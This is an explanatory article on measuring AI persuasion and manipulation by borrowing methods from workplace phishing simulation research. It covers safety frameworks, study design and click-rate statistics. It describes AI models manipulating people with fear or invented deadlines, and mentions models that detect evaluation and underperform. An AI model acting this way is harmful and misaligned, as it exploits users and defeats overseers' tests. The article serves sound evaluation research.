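# Measuring AI persuasion and deception with methods from phishing simulation research

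## What phishing simulations measure and why AI evaluators face the same problem

Phishing is the use of fraudulent messages to get people to click a link, give up a password or send money. In a phishing simulation, an organisation sends its own staff a harmless fake phishing email and records how they respond. Organisations have run these simulations for about two decades, to train people and to give managers a figure they can track from month to month. Researchers have also used these figures to study their own questions, and have had to work out what the figures measure, how repeated testing affects people and when an employer may deceive its staff.

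Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now need related figures. Before they release a model, they want to know how well it can change what people believe or do, by honest or dishonest means. Phishing researchers faced many of the same difficulties first.

### One fake email, from the lure to the monthly figure

Researchers call the workplace version an embedded phishing exercise because staff receive the test during their ordinary work. In an invented example, the security team at a hospital with 2,000 staff first chooses a lure, the story in the email, such as an expiring password or a conference invitation. The team can send everyone the same text, or it can write to one person using facts about them, which is called spear phishing. Some lures are much harder for a given audience to recognise than others, and the US standards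 agency NIST has a method for rating this difficulty, the Phish Scale. The team also sets a date and gives each recipient a separate link so it can see who clicked.

The team then sends the email. Some staff never open it, while others delete it, report it as suspicious, or click the link. Those who click usually land on a training page that explains the exercise and lists the signs that could have revealed that the email was fake. In some exercises, the link leads first to an imitation login page, and the team counts how many people enter a password. No criminal obtains anything, and people who deleted the email may never learn that it was a test.

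At the end of the month the team reports a click rate. Suppose the team sent 2,000 emails, the mail server delivered 1,900, recipients opened 950, and 114 people clicked. The click rate is then 5.7%, 6% or 12%, depending on the denominator. The team may also give a report rate, the share of recipients who reported the email. If the click rate doubles the next month, the staff may have grown careless or the team may have picked a more convincing lure, and you can't tell which from the click rate alone. It measures only how many of these people clicked this link on this day, while managers usually want to know how the hospital would fare against a real criminal.

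### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is the broadest term that AI evaluators use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. Deception is a type of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief.

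*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) uses a healthcare example to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A model that gives someone the facts they need to make a good healthcare decision is using rational, harmless persuasion. A model that uses fear to push them into an ill-informed decision is manipulating them, even if it says nothing false. The email about an expiring password is deception because the sender knows that no password is expiring.

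The word "deliberately" is easy to apply to a phishing email, because a person chose the false story, but harder to apply to a language model, because people disagree about whether the system intends anything. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI avoids this question by defining deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including cases where a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms. An evaluator who uses this definition has to show a pattern of false beliefs, which is easier than showing an intention.

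Researchers cannot tell from a change of mind alone which kind of influence produced it. Two people may buy the same food supplement, one after weighing good evidence and the other after being frightened. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because it includes the effect of fair arguments as well as unfair ones.

### Capability, efficacy and propensity

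A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform well. If a skilled user can instruct a model to talk people out of a sound investment, the model has that capability, even if it never does this with ordinary customers. Efficacy is how much the model's attempts change what people believe or do, compared with a control condition. If 30% of people who chat with a model choose a certain supplement, compared with 22% of people who only read a leaflet, the model's efficacy in that test is eight percentage points. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. A model that invents a deadline in 15 out of 100 conversations has a propensity of 15% for that tactic, which an evaluator can measure from the transcripts alone.

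A related measure is how often a model tries to persuade at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports these attempt rates. In August 2025, four leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus, attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on unambiguously harmful ones. These rates measure the models' willingness to persuade and don't show whether anyone would have believed them.

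Akbulut and colleagues found in a study of 10,101 participants that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. If it did, evaluators could save money by analyzing transcripts instead of recruiting human participants.

A click rate is closest to efficacy, but it usually lacks the control condition. The hospital in the example does not send half its staff an honest email containing a link and subtract that group's click rate. Its result therefore includes people who click on most links they receive.

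### Who wants the measurements

Google has the most explicit threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets rules for severe risks from its most capable models, based on Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. The current wording is in version 3.1 (Google, 2026), published on 17 April 2026 and still the newest edition five months later, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The level covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, to the point where one could reasonably expect additional harm at severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google marks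 the level as exploratory and warns that it may change considerably.

Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations to judge how close the model is to each level. If the model reaches an alert threshold, which is set somewhat below the level, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response. If the model reaches the level, a general release requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

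Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong done to anyone whose reasoning a manipulator tries to bypass, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the attempt works. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google explained that its framework deals with outcome harms, so the manipulation threshold depends on how well manipulation works at a scale no experimenter could reproduce. An experiment can show that a model changes beliefs and behaviour, and by how much. Showing that the harm would reach "severe scale" also requires an argument about who would misuse the model and whom they would target. That argument takes up space, and the assessment against the manipulation threshold in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to about eleven pages, more than the equivalent assessments for weapons or for cyber attacks.

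In the European Union, the demand to assess AI manipulation comes from *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the AI Act. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers who follow it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, with particular concern for long exchanges and for influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

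Signatories also agree that their evaluations must have external validity, meaning that results must be a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. One way to show this is to document how the test setting differs from the real one. Phishing researchers would use the term ecological validity for the match between test conditions and those in which the behaviour normally occurs.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives five criteria for tracking a risk: it should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous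 or irremediable". Persuasion probably fit the last criterion poorly, since opinions tend to change slowly and can change back. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal, including from Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought persuasion might now be treated as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core category of risk.

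OpenAI has since returned to the subject because of new legal requirements. On 28 May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets the EU code and a Californian statute, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* again lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, but covers it in a single paragraph, whereas cyber offence, weapons and loss of control each have a table of three tiers. In that paragraph OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluating the model beforehand.

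This position has some merit, because monitoring takes place in the real world and researchers don't have to deceive volunteers or ask whether a laboratory is realistic. It is roughly like a hospital giving up fake phishing emails and studying its incident log instead. But an incident log records harm only after it has begun, and a company that monitors its own service sees the messages its model writes but not how they affect people who read them elsewhere. The position is also hard to reconcile with the EU code, which includes model evaluations among the five elements in the analysis of every identified risk. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation.

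### Knowledge, consent and harm

If a hospital tells staff that a fake phishing email will arrive on Tuesday morning, they will look out for it, and the click rate will show how well they spot phishing when they expect it, which they normally do not. If the hospital doesn't tell them, it observes their ordinary behaviour, but they never agreed to take part. In both cases the exercise has to stop before it does damage, so the team may count clicks but may not take money from anyone's bank account to see how much a criminal would have got.

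AI evaluators face the same problem, though most of them have settled on a different compromise. Their participants usually know they are in a study, but the researchers hide its purpose. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal and afterwards debriefed participants, using a video, a text and a compulsory quiz to explain what they had concealed and why. This approach respects people more than an unannounced email does, but it is less realistic. Someone paid to chat with a model for research may be more trusting or more suspicious than usual, and it is hard to tell which. King warns that behaviour in the controlled setting does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

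Akbulut and colleagues write that it is "not defensible to induce real harm" in human experiments, so they measured small and ostensible harms and treated them as indicators of larger ones. An experiment under that rule cannot directly test whether a small effect on a supplement choice indicates anything about effects on an election or a person's life savings.

AI evaluators also face a risk that security teams do not, because a model, unlike a fake email, may recognise that it is being tested and hold back. The EU code therefore obliges signatories to minimise that risk in their evaluations.

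### Testing the recipient and testing the sender

The largest limit of the comparison is that the two tests assess different parties. In a typical phishing simulation, the security team sends the same lure to different recipients to learn which departments click and whether they click less after training. In a model evaluation, the model is the sender, and the evaluator recruits people to learn about the model.

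Let Y(s, r) be 1 if recipient r does what sender s wants, and 0 if not. The security team holds s constant and compares averages of Y over different groups of recipients. The AI evaluator assigns similar groups of recipients to different senders (one model, another model, a leaflet) and compares those averages. The security team is measuring how gullible recipients are, so differences in how convincing the lures are spoil its comparison. The evaluator is measuring how convincing the senders are, and needs the groups to be equally gullible. A phishing study showing that click rates vary with the lure therefore casts doubt on a security manager's monthly figure, but gives an AI evaluator evidence that the sender matters.

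Y also depends on which model is paired with which person. Akbulut and colleagues stress that manipulation succeeds only between a particular model and a particular person, and an average can hide this. A model that manipulates only 2 people in 100 looks weak, but the EU definition includes targeting a few people with high-stakes decisions to make, and in such cases those two successes matter most.

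A phishing email also makes only one attempt and cannot respond to a recipient's doubts, while a chatbot can ask what the doubts are and reply to them several times. Google's threshold and the EU definition both refer to influence over a series of exchanges, and a click rate from a single email is poor evidence about that kind of influence.

Finally, clicks are an imperfect measure of belief. Some people click from habit or curiosity without believing the email, while others believe it but put off clicking. Conversation studies usually ask participants to rate their own opinion before and after the conversation. These ratings come closer to measuring belief, but a participant can move ten points on a scale and never act on it. Phishing exercises have the advantage of recording something a person actually did, at work, with no researcher to please.

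## Field exercises in organisations and what a click rate measures

From mid-2012 to 2015, NIST ran twelve phishing exercises on one of its own offices, which had about 70 staff. In one exercise 1.6% of them clicked, and in another 49.3% did. The office had little turnover and its staff took security training every year, so a change in their gullibility is unlikely to explain the gap. Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018) investigated the cause in *User Context*, and NIST researchers later used the findings to build a scale for rating phishing emails.

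### What moves a click rate

Much of the variation in click rates comes from the lure. For *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent three different emails to 450 students each, and the click rates were 78%, 45% and 42%. In a long-run study of more than 19,000 staff, 1.8% fell for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about vacation policy, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. A slide from Dameff's 2025 talk on the same study, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, states that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate.

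The success rate of the same lure can also change over time. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* cites figures from Cofense, a company that sells phishing simulations, for an email about an online order. Its success rate rose from 4.4% in the first quarter of 2018 to 18.4% in the second, though Cofense's mix of customers may also have changed. Click rates tend to fall when the same email is repeated. The NIST office received the same package-delivery email three times, and its click rate fell from 28.6% to 12.2% and then 7.7%. The staff may have become better at recognising phishing in general, or only at recognising that email.

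Some recorded clicks don't come from people. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, warn that security gateways, antivirus programs and browser extensions may open links automatically to check them, which the simulation platform records as clicks. Mail filters lower the click count when they stop the test email before anyone sees it.

These parts fit into a short formula. Let D be the share of emails that the server delivers, O the share of delivered emails that people open, C the share of openers who click, and A the share of recipients for whom only software opened the link. The recorded click rate, per email sent, is then

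R = D × O × C + A.

In the hospital example from the previous section, D was 0.95, O was 0.5 and C was 0.12, which gives a click rate of 5.7%. If the hospital installs a scanner that opens the link for another 3% of recipients, the platform will record 8.7%, although staff behaved no differently. Only C reflects how people judged the email once they had read it, and C also depends on the lure, the date and the recipient's job.

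### The recipient's job

After three and a half years of exercises, NIST's security staff still could not tell from the click rates whether the training worked. In 2016, Greene and colleagues therefore added a short survey to three more exercises in the same office. In these exercises, 11.6% of the staff fell for an email about a new voicemail, 9.1% for an order confirmation, and 20.5% for an email about an unpaid invoice, which had an attachment to open.

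Greene and colleagues concluded that people interpret the clues in an email through their own work context. Many of those who opened the invoice handled payments as part of their job. One thought of a missed payment on a contract, and another remembered a genuine vendor email about unpaid invoices. Those who clicked worried about what would happen if they failed to act, while those who didn't worried about malware. Colleagues with no authority to buy anything wondered why they had received an invoice. Several people looked up the sender in the staff directory and found no such person. The sender's address appeared to be from NIST, which reassured some people and prompted others to check.

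The survey was small, with answers from 10 of the 15 people who opened the invoice and 15 of the 58 who did not, and all of them were explaining a decision they had already made. Their explanation does fit the click rates, though. An accounts clerk may open a false invoice because she is conscientious about real ones, so a high click rate in a finance department is weak evidence that its staff are careless.

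Someone about to retire has more reason to listen to an AI model's advice on pensions than a student does. If an evaluator tests a model on topics that mean little to the participants, the result may understate how much the model could influence them on a topic that matters to them.

### How the Phish Scale rates an email

*A Phish Scale* (Steves, Greene and Theofanos, 2019) turned this finding into a method, and the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) gives the current instructions. The rater first counts cues, the features of an email that could give it away or draw the reader in. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a link whose text hides its real address, a generic greeting and a limited-time offer. Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes and two grammatical ones add five to the total. An email with 1 to 8 cues has "few", 9 to 14 is "some",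 and 15 or more is "many". More cues give the reader more chances to notice that something is wrong.

The rater then scores premise alignment, which is how well the story fits the people who will receive it. This takes five scores, each 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8:

- E1: how closely the email mimics a workplace process
- E2: how relevant it is to the recipients' work
- E3: how well it matches current events, inside or outside the workplace
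- E4: how much it makes people worry about not clicking
- E5: how much training or warning they have had about this kind of email

The alignment rating is E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 − E5, so it can run from −8 to 32. A rating of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. The two results together give the difficulty:

| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
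| Few (1–8) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose the hospital's email about an expiring password has ten cues and scores 6, 6, 2 and 6 on the first four elements. Staff have had some training on such emails, so the fifth score, which is subtracted, is 4. The alignment rating is 16, which is medium, and the email is moderately difficult. If the hospital is replacing its login system that week, the third score might rise from 2 to 8. The rating would then be 22, and the same email would be very difficult. The scale therefore rates an email's difficulty for a particular audience at a particular time.

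Steves and colleagues applied the scale to seven NIST exercises. The three emails it rated very difficult had click rates of 20.5%, 43.8% and 49.3%, and the other four had rates between 8.7% and 11.6%. The two groups are clearly separated, but this doesn't test the scale, because Steves and colleagues had used the same click rates to set the cutoffs for "few", "some" and "many" cues. One of the three very difficult emails had 14 cues, and one more would have made it only moderately difficult. The scale also gives every cue the same weight, although a forged sender address may matter far more than a spelling mistake. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023) reported in *How to Scale a Phish* that people who run training programmes consider the scale useful overall, but this doesn't show whether it predicts clicks in a new organisation.

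### A test with 12,511 employees

Rozema and Davis tried the scale on a much larger group, the staff of a US financial technology company. They randomly assigned employees to three groups. One group of 6,023 watched video lectures about phishing and similar attacks, and another of 6,026 watched the lectures and then practised on sample emails. A control group of 462 had no training until the study was over. It was small because the company had to train most of its staff every year.

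Over the next three months each person received one of nineteen fake emails, chosen at random. Members of the company's security staff had sorted the emails into easy, medium and hard. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard.

Rozema and Davis report an effect size of η² = 0.007 for difficulty, which means that difficulty accounted for less than 1% of the variation in clicking. Yet the click rate doubled, from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones. Most people didn't click on either kind, so knowing the difficulty helps little in predicting what any one person will do. In a company of 1,000 people, however, it is the difference between 70 clicks and 150. An AI evaluator who published only an effect size like this could make a model look harmless when it had doubled the number of people who complied.

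Rozema and Davis's experiment is good evidence that some lures catch twice as many people as others, but weaker evidence that anyone can predict which ones by following NIST's instructions for the Phish Scale. They counted 13 to 17 cues in the easy emails and 14 to 18 in the hard ones, so the two groups barely differ in cues. One email about security vulnerabilities was in the hard group, although its 18 cues and low alignment would make it least difficult by NIST's table. A notice about an undelivered email was in the easy group, although its 13 cues and high alignment would make it very difficult.

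The training made no clear difference. Trained staff clicked 10.5% of the time and the control group 9.8% (p = 0.450), while 9.7% of trained staff and 8.9% of the control group reported the email (p = 0.417). A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks with training to 3.5 points more, so a large overall benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

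Training may also have helped with the hard emails. The gap in click rates between hard and easy emails was 9 to 10 percentage points smaller among trained staff than in the control group. Rozema and Davis count this hypothesis as unsupported, although the test of whether the effect of training varied with difficulty gave p = 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Probably fewer than 200 people in the control group received a hard email, so settling the question would require a larger control group.

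### Holding the lure constant

Most organisations have no control group and compare one month with the next. Geitman (2018), in *Efficacy of Embedded Phishing Training*, made a similar comparison at a financial institution, where 924 employees received two fake emails within two weeks. Geitman took the change in click rates as a sign that the training had worked, but it could also mean that the second email was easier to recognise.

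Siadati, Palka and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Embedded Phishing Exercises*, studied bias in such evaluations with far more data. Their records covered 115,080 test emails sent to 19,180 people in a single organisation, or six emails per person. Most earlier studies had been too small to measure the factors that might distort their results. Siadati and colleagues therefore developed methods to correct for some sources of bias, then used the corrected data to judge whether the exercises had worked. According to Geitman's summary, exercises followed by training made employees less susceptible, but probably did little for people who fall for unpersuasive emails. An average over all six emails would hide this difference because it mixes persuasive emails with unpersuasive ones.

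A security team can remove the effect of the lure by varying the order in which staff receive the emails. Suppose the team splits staff at random into two halves. The first half gets lure A in January, then training, then lure B in March. Its click rate falls from 20% to 10%, so training seems to have halved it. The second half gets the same training but the lures in the opposite order, and 11% click on B in January and 18% on A in March. Clicks on A were therefore 20% before training and 18% after, and clicks on B were 11% before and 10% after. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from switching to an easier email, and the team would still need an untrained group to show that training caused the small drop that remains. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports an experiment on embedded training that sent the emails in random order and at random times, which deals with the effect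 of timing as well.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In *Influential factors of Phishing awareness training*, Sutter et al. (2022) drew on 144 simulated attacks and 31,000 participants. They warn that testing groups with different lures biases the results, for example when an email imitates a service that nobody in one group knows. Most studies avoid the issue by staying within one organisation. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) is an exception, with 68,743 emails from 96 campaigns in 36 organisations. Such data can be used to compare sectors or departments, but the comparison is fair only if the groups received similar lures.

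This can go badly wrong. In an invented example, two companies, Northern and Southern, each send 1,000 test emails, one company a week after the other. Northern mostly uses easy lures and Southern mostly uses hard ones.

| Company | Clicks on easy lures | Clicks on hard lures | All clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 48 of 800 (6%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) |
| Southern | 8 of 200 (4%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 128 of 1,000 (12.8%) |

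Southern's staff clicked less often than Northern's on both the easy and the hard lures, even though Northern has the lower overall click rate. If each company had sent equal numbers of easy and hard lures, Northern's rate would have been 13% and Southern's 9.5%.

The same thing can happen when two developers test their models on different people. Suppose both ask volunteers to talk with a model that argues for a policy. The first developer recruits mostly undecided people, and its model convinces 270 of 900 undecided volunteers (30%) and 5 of 100 opponents (5%). The second recruits mostly opponents, and its model convinces 108 of 300 undecided volunteers (36%) and 56 of 700 opponents (8%). The published success rates are 27.5% and 16.4%, so the first model looks far more persuasive. With equal numbers of undecided people and opponents, the rates would be 17.5% and 22%. A regulator who relied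 on the published rates would mistake the less persuasive model for the more persuasive one. The ranking could also reverse if the audiences matched but one developer chose an easier task, such as recommending a cheap supplement rather than a risky investment.

Reweighting gives a clear ranking in these examples because one side is better in both columns. If one model did better with undecided people and the other with opponents, the ranking would depend on the mix, and the evaluator would have to say which audience a real manipulator would probably target.

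### Clicks, passwords and reports

Security teams can also record what people do after they click. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), researchers ran an exercise in which 26% of employees clicked, 17% entered data on the page that followed, and 11% reported the email. In NIST's exercise with an email about compromised security tokens, 8.7% of about 5,000 staff clicked, but only 2.1% entered their login details.

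The number of people who entered data was about two thirds of the number who clicked in the first exercise, and about a quarter in the second. So you can't estimate password entries by multiplying a click rate by a standard fraction. Steves and colleagues think the request for login details itself made NIST staff suspicious, since their yearly training stressed never sharing them. An organisation with a high click rate may therefore lose fewer passwords than one with a lower rate.

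Of the three outcomes, entering a password usually comes closest to harm, because it gives the criminal something to use. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* recorded both clicks and password entries but counted only the entries as failures. It could not verify that the passwords were real, and some people type nonsense into a page they distrust. Even a real password may be useless to a thief if the account requires a second proof of identity. Some attacks never ask for a password. The invoice email at NIST imitated one that used an attachment to spread ransomware, software that locks files and demands payment, and in such an attack the dangerous step is opening the attachment.

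An employee who reports an email can protect colleagues who haven't opened it yet, so the report rate measures something the click rate doesn't. At the company that Rozema and Davis studied, half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. Among the 17 emails that received both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click in 53% of cases. The report rate misses some people who phone the help desk instead of pressing the report button. A person can also click and then report, so the two rates are not opposites. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) measured clicks, dangerous actions and reports separately, so it didn't have to use one as a stand-in for another.

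AI evaluators have similar choices in what they measure. A change in a participant's stated opinion is rather like a click, while giving up part of their study payment on the model's advice is closer to entering a password. Evaluators could also ask participants whether they noticed any manipulation. If many did, a model used on the public might soon attract complaints and warnings, even if it fooled some people first.

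### Choosing the denominator

NIST's guide divides clicks by the number of people who were sent the email. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), a study of warnings on emails with forged senders, instead counts only people who opened the email. This makes sense because the warning appeared inside the email and could not affect anyone who left it unopened. Of those who opened it, 48.9% clicked without a warning and 37.2% clicked with one.

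Measuring clicks only among people who opened the email makes less sense when the emails have different subject lines. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people open lure A and 100 of them click, while 800 of 1,000 open lure B and 240 click. Lure A has the higher click rate among those who opened it, 50% to 30%, but lure B got 240 people to click and lure A only 100, partly because more people opened lure B.

Counting opens is unreliable. Security teams usually count them with a tiny image that loads when someone opens the email, but many mail programs block images. In the company exercise where 26% of employees clicked, the researchers could confirm only that at least 6% had loaded the image. Everyone who clicked had to open the email first, so the image must have missed most of the people who opened it.

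Surveys introduce another distortion. In *Phishing in an Academic Community*, 59% of the students who opened the emails clicked, but among those who also answered a later survey, about 70% had clicked. The survey respondents were not typical of the students who got the email, and AI evaluators rely almost entirely on people who agree to answer questions.

### Building a fair test of a model

An evaluator who wants to compare models can avoid most of these problems through the design of the study. All the models should get the same tasks, and the evaluator should assign people to models at random, over the same period. Using many tasks also helps, because results from ten thousand participants who all discuss the same two topics would be precise for those topics but could easily mislead about a third. The evaluator can also rate the difficulty of each task in advance by trying it with text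 written by people. Rating difficulty after seeing the models' results would repeat the mistake of fitting the Phish Scale to the clicks it was supposed to explain.

Two more groups of participants make the results easier to interpret. One gets a benign message, such as plain information on the same topic, and the other gets a message from a human trying to persuade them. Suppose 24% of people choose a certain savings product after talking to the model, 22% after reading the human's message, and 18% after reading plain information. The model's effect is then six percentage points, and its advantage over the human is two. The first figure shows whether the model influences people. The second is more relevant to Google's threshold, which concerns additional harm compared with a world without generative AI, where a manipulator would have to write the messages or hire someone who could.

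When an evaluator compares a model with a human writer, the result depends on the writer's skill and effort. A model can outperform a bored student much more easily than a professional fundraiser, so the evaluator should state who wrote the messages, how long they had and what they were paid. If the model can hold a conversation and the human only writes a leaflet, any difference in results may also reflect the format. A model that only equals a skilled writer may still add to the danger if it can write to far more people for the same money, but a success rate per person doesn't measure that.

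Finally, the evaluator has to decide how to count people who leave early. Suppose 1,000 randomly assigned people start talking to each of two models. The first model is pushy, so 400 people quit, and it convinces 120 of the 600 who stay. The second keeps 900 people and convinces 135 of them. The first model has the higher success rate among those who finished (20% against 15%), but the second has the higher rate among everyone who started (13.5% against 12%) if those who quit are counted as unconvinced. Random assignment makes the starting groups comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the people who stay are comparable, so the main result should count everyone who started.

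## Long-run studies of people tested again and again

Most organisations send fake phishing emails to the same staff every month or two, for years. By the tenth email, some recipients have clicked and seen a training page, some have heard a colleague complain about the last test, and some have left. The earlier tests may therefore have affected that month's click rate. AI evaluators face the same problem when they recruit the same volunteers for a second study, or ask one volunteer to talk to a model five times.

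### Four studies of training

For *Phishing in Organizations*, Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun worked with a company of more than 56,000 people. Over 15 months from July 2019, the company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff. Half of them saw a training page whenever they fell for an email. The half with training clicked 3,593 times and the half without it 3,087 times, or roughly 6.1% and 5.2% of the emails each half received. The half with training also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

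Responses to a questionnaire suggest a possible reason. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page meant that a security system had stopped a real attack. This explanation is tentative, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

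*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, who received up to eight simulated phishing emails between January and October 2023. The organisation randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the control group. Staff fell far more often for the vacation-policy email than for the Outlook one. After adjusting for the lure and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimated that training cut the odds of failing by 9.5% (95% confidence interval: 5% to 14%).

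*Content, Nudges and Incentives* reports a much shorter study, in which a Swiss company sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 staff over six weeks in 2021. Some people saw a training page as soon as they entered a password. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received no feedback. Among control group members who fell for at least one email, 7.9% fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the warning.

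The warning did not explain how to recognise phishing, yet it worked about as well as the training page. The researchers concluded that people benefited from the reminder rather than the lesson. They also interviewed 25 staff, 20 of whom had failed at least twice. Almost none of those who had seen the page had read it all, often for lack of time, and many valued the regular reminder to be careful. The researchers' conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The three percentages represent about ten people, one person and two people, and the study never tested a reminder alone, because every reminder came with either a lesson or a threat.

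Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report the largest improvement. They followed more than 1,300 staff at 20 companies owned by one European group through 2024. Anyone who fell for an email had to finish a short course before returning to normal work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, and averaged 4.2% over the last three months.

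| Study | Emails per person | Untrained group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phishing in Organizations* | 8 in 15 months | Yes | About 0.9 points more clicks with training |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 8 in 10 months | Yes | 1.7 points fewer clicks with training |
| *Content, Nudges and Incentives* | 3 in 6 weeks | Yes | Fewer people fell for all three emails |
| Tóth and colleagues | Up to 10 in 12 months | No | Success rate fell by about half |

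### Why the results differ

The companies that Tóth and colleagues studied trained everyone, so nobody knows how untrained staff would have done over the same year. The emails also changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. The lowest monthly figure came in August, when nearly all staff were away for a week.

Tóth and colleagues also found that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. They concluded that training made people 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. But the figure is no evidence that the training worked, because it could be about as high if nobody learned anything. If everyone got ten emails, had a 5.1% chance of falling for each one (the average in this study), and learned nothing, about 41% of people would fall for at least one email, and 78% of those would fall for only one. Some people are more careless than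 others, so the real figure without learning would be somewhat lower than 78%.

The three randomised studies spaced their emails differently. If the benefit comes from a reminder, it should fade with time. The Swiss company sent an email about every two weeks and had a clear drop in repeated failures. The healthcare organisation sent one roughly every month and had a small benefit, while the staff in *Phishing in Organizations* received emails nearly two months apart and showed no benefit. This pattern fits the reminder theory, but the organisations differed in many other ways. A proper test would randomly assign staff in one organisation to different gaps between emails.

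The studies also averaged over different groups of people. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* compared only people who had already failed, whereas Ho and colleagues averaged over all staff. Only 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, so about nine in ten people in the training groups had not seen a training page when the second email arrived. If a training page cut a person's risk from 20% to 15%, but only one person in ten had seen it, the group's average would fall by half a percentage point.

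A study's findings can also depend on which outcome it measures. At the Swiss company, the training page significantly reduced password entries but not clicks. Ho and colleagues counted only clicks, so they could have missed a reduction in password entries.

Ho and colleagues suggest that early laboratory studies found larger benefits because their participants engaged more with the training. Volunteers in one such study spent 15 minutes on it, while more than half of the training sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds. Staff who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than those who saw one but did not complete it. This may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish lessons, although people who completed an ordinary page of advice showed no such benefit. Forcing people to finish training may not help. At the Swiss company,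 compulsory training made no significant difference to people who had failed twice, but there were few of them and they received at most one more test email.

These studies suggest that ordinary training pages are unlikely to have a large, lasting benefit. The pages could still have a small benefit, or a larger one that lasts a few weeks.

### Whether one click leads to another

Security teams often keep lists of people who repeatedly click on simulated phishing emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these people have developed a bad habit, using records from a large research university. The records cover 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 staff in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.47% of the emails. The rate of password entry was 2.99%, but the platform recorded it for only some campaigns, so dividing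 2.99% by 12.47% would not give the share of clickers who entered a password.

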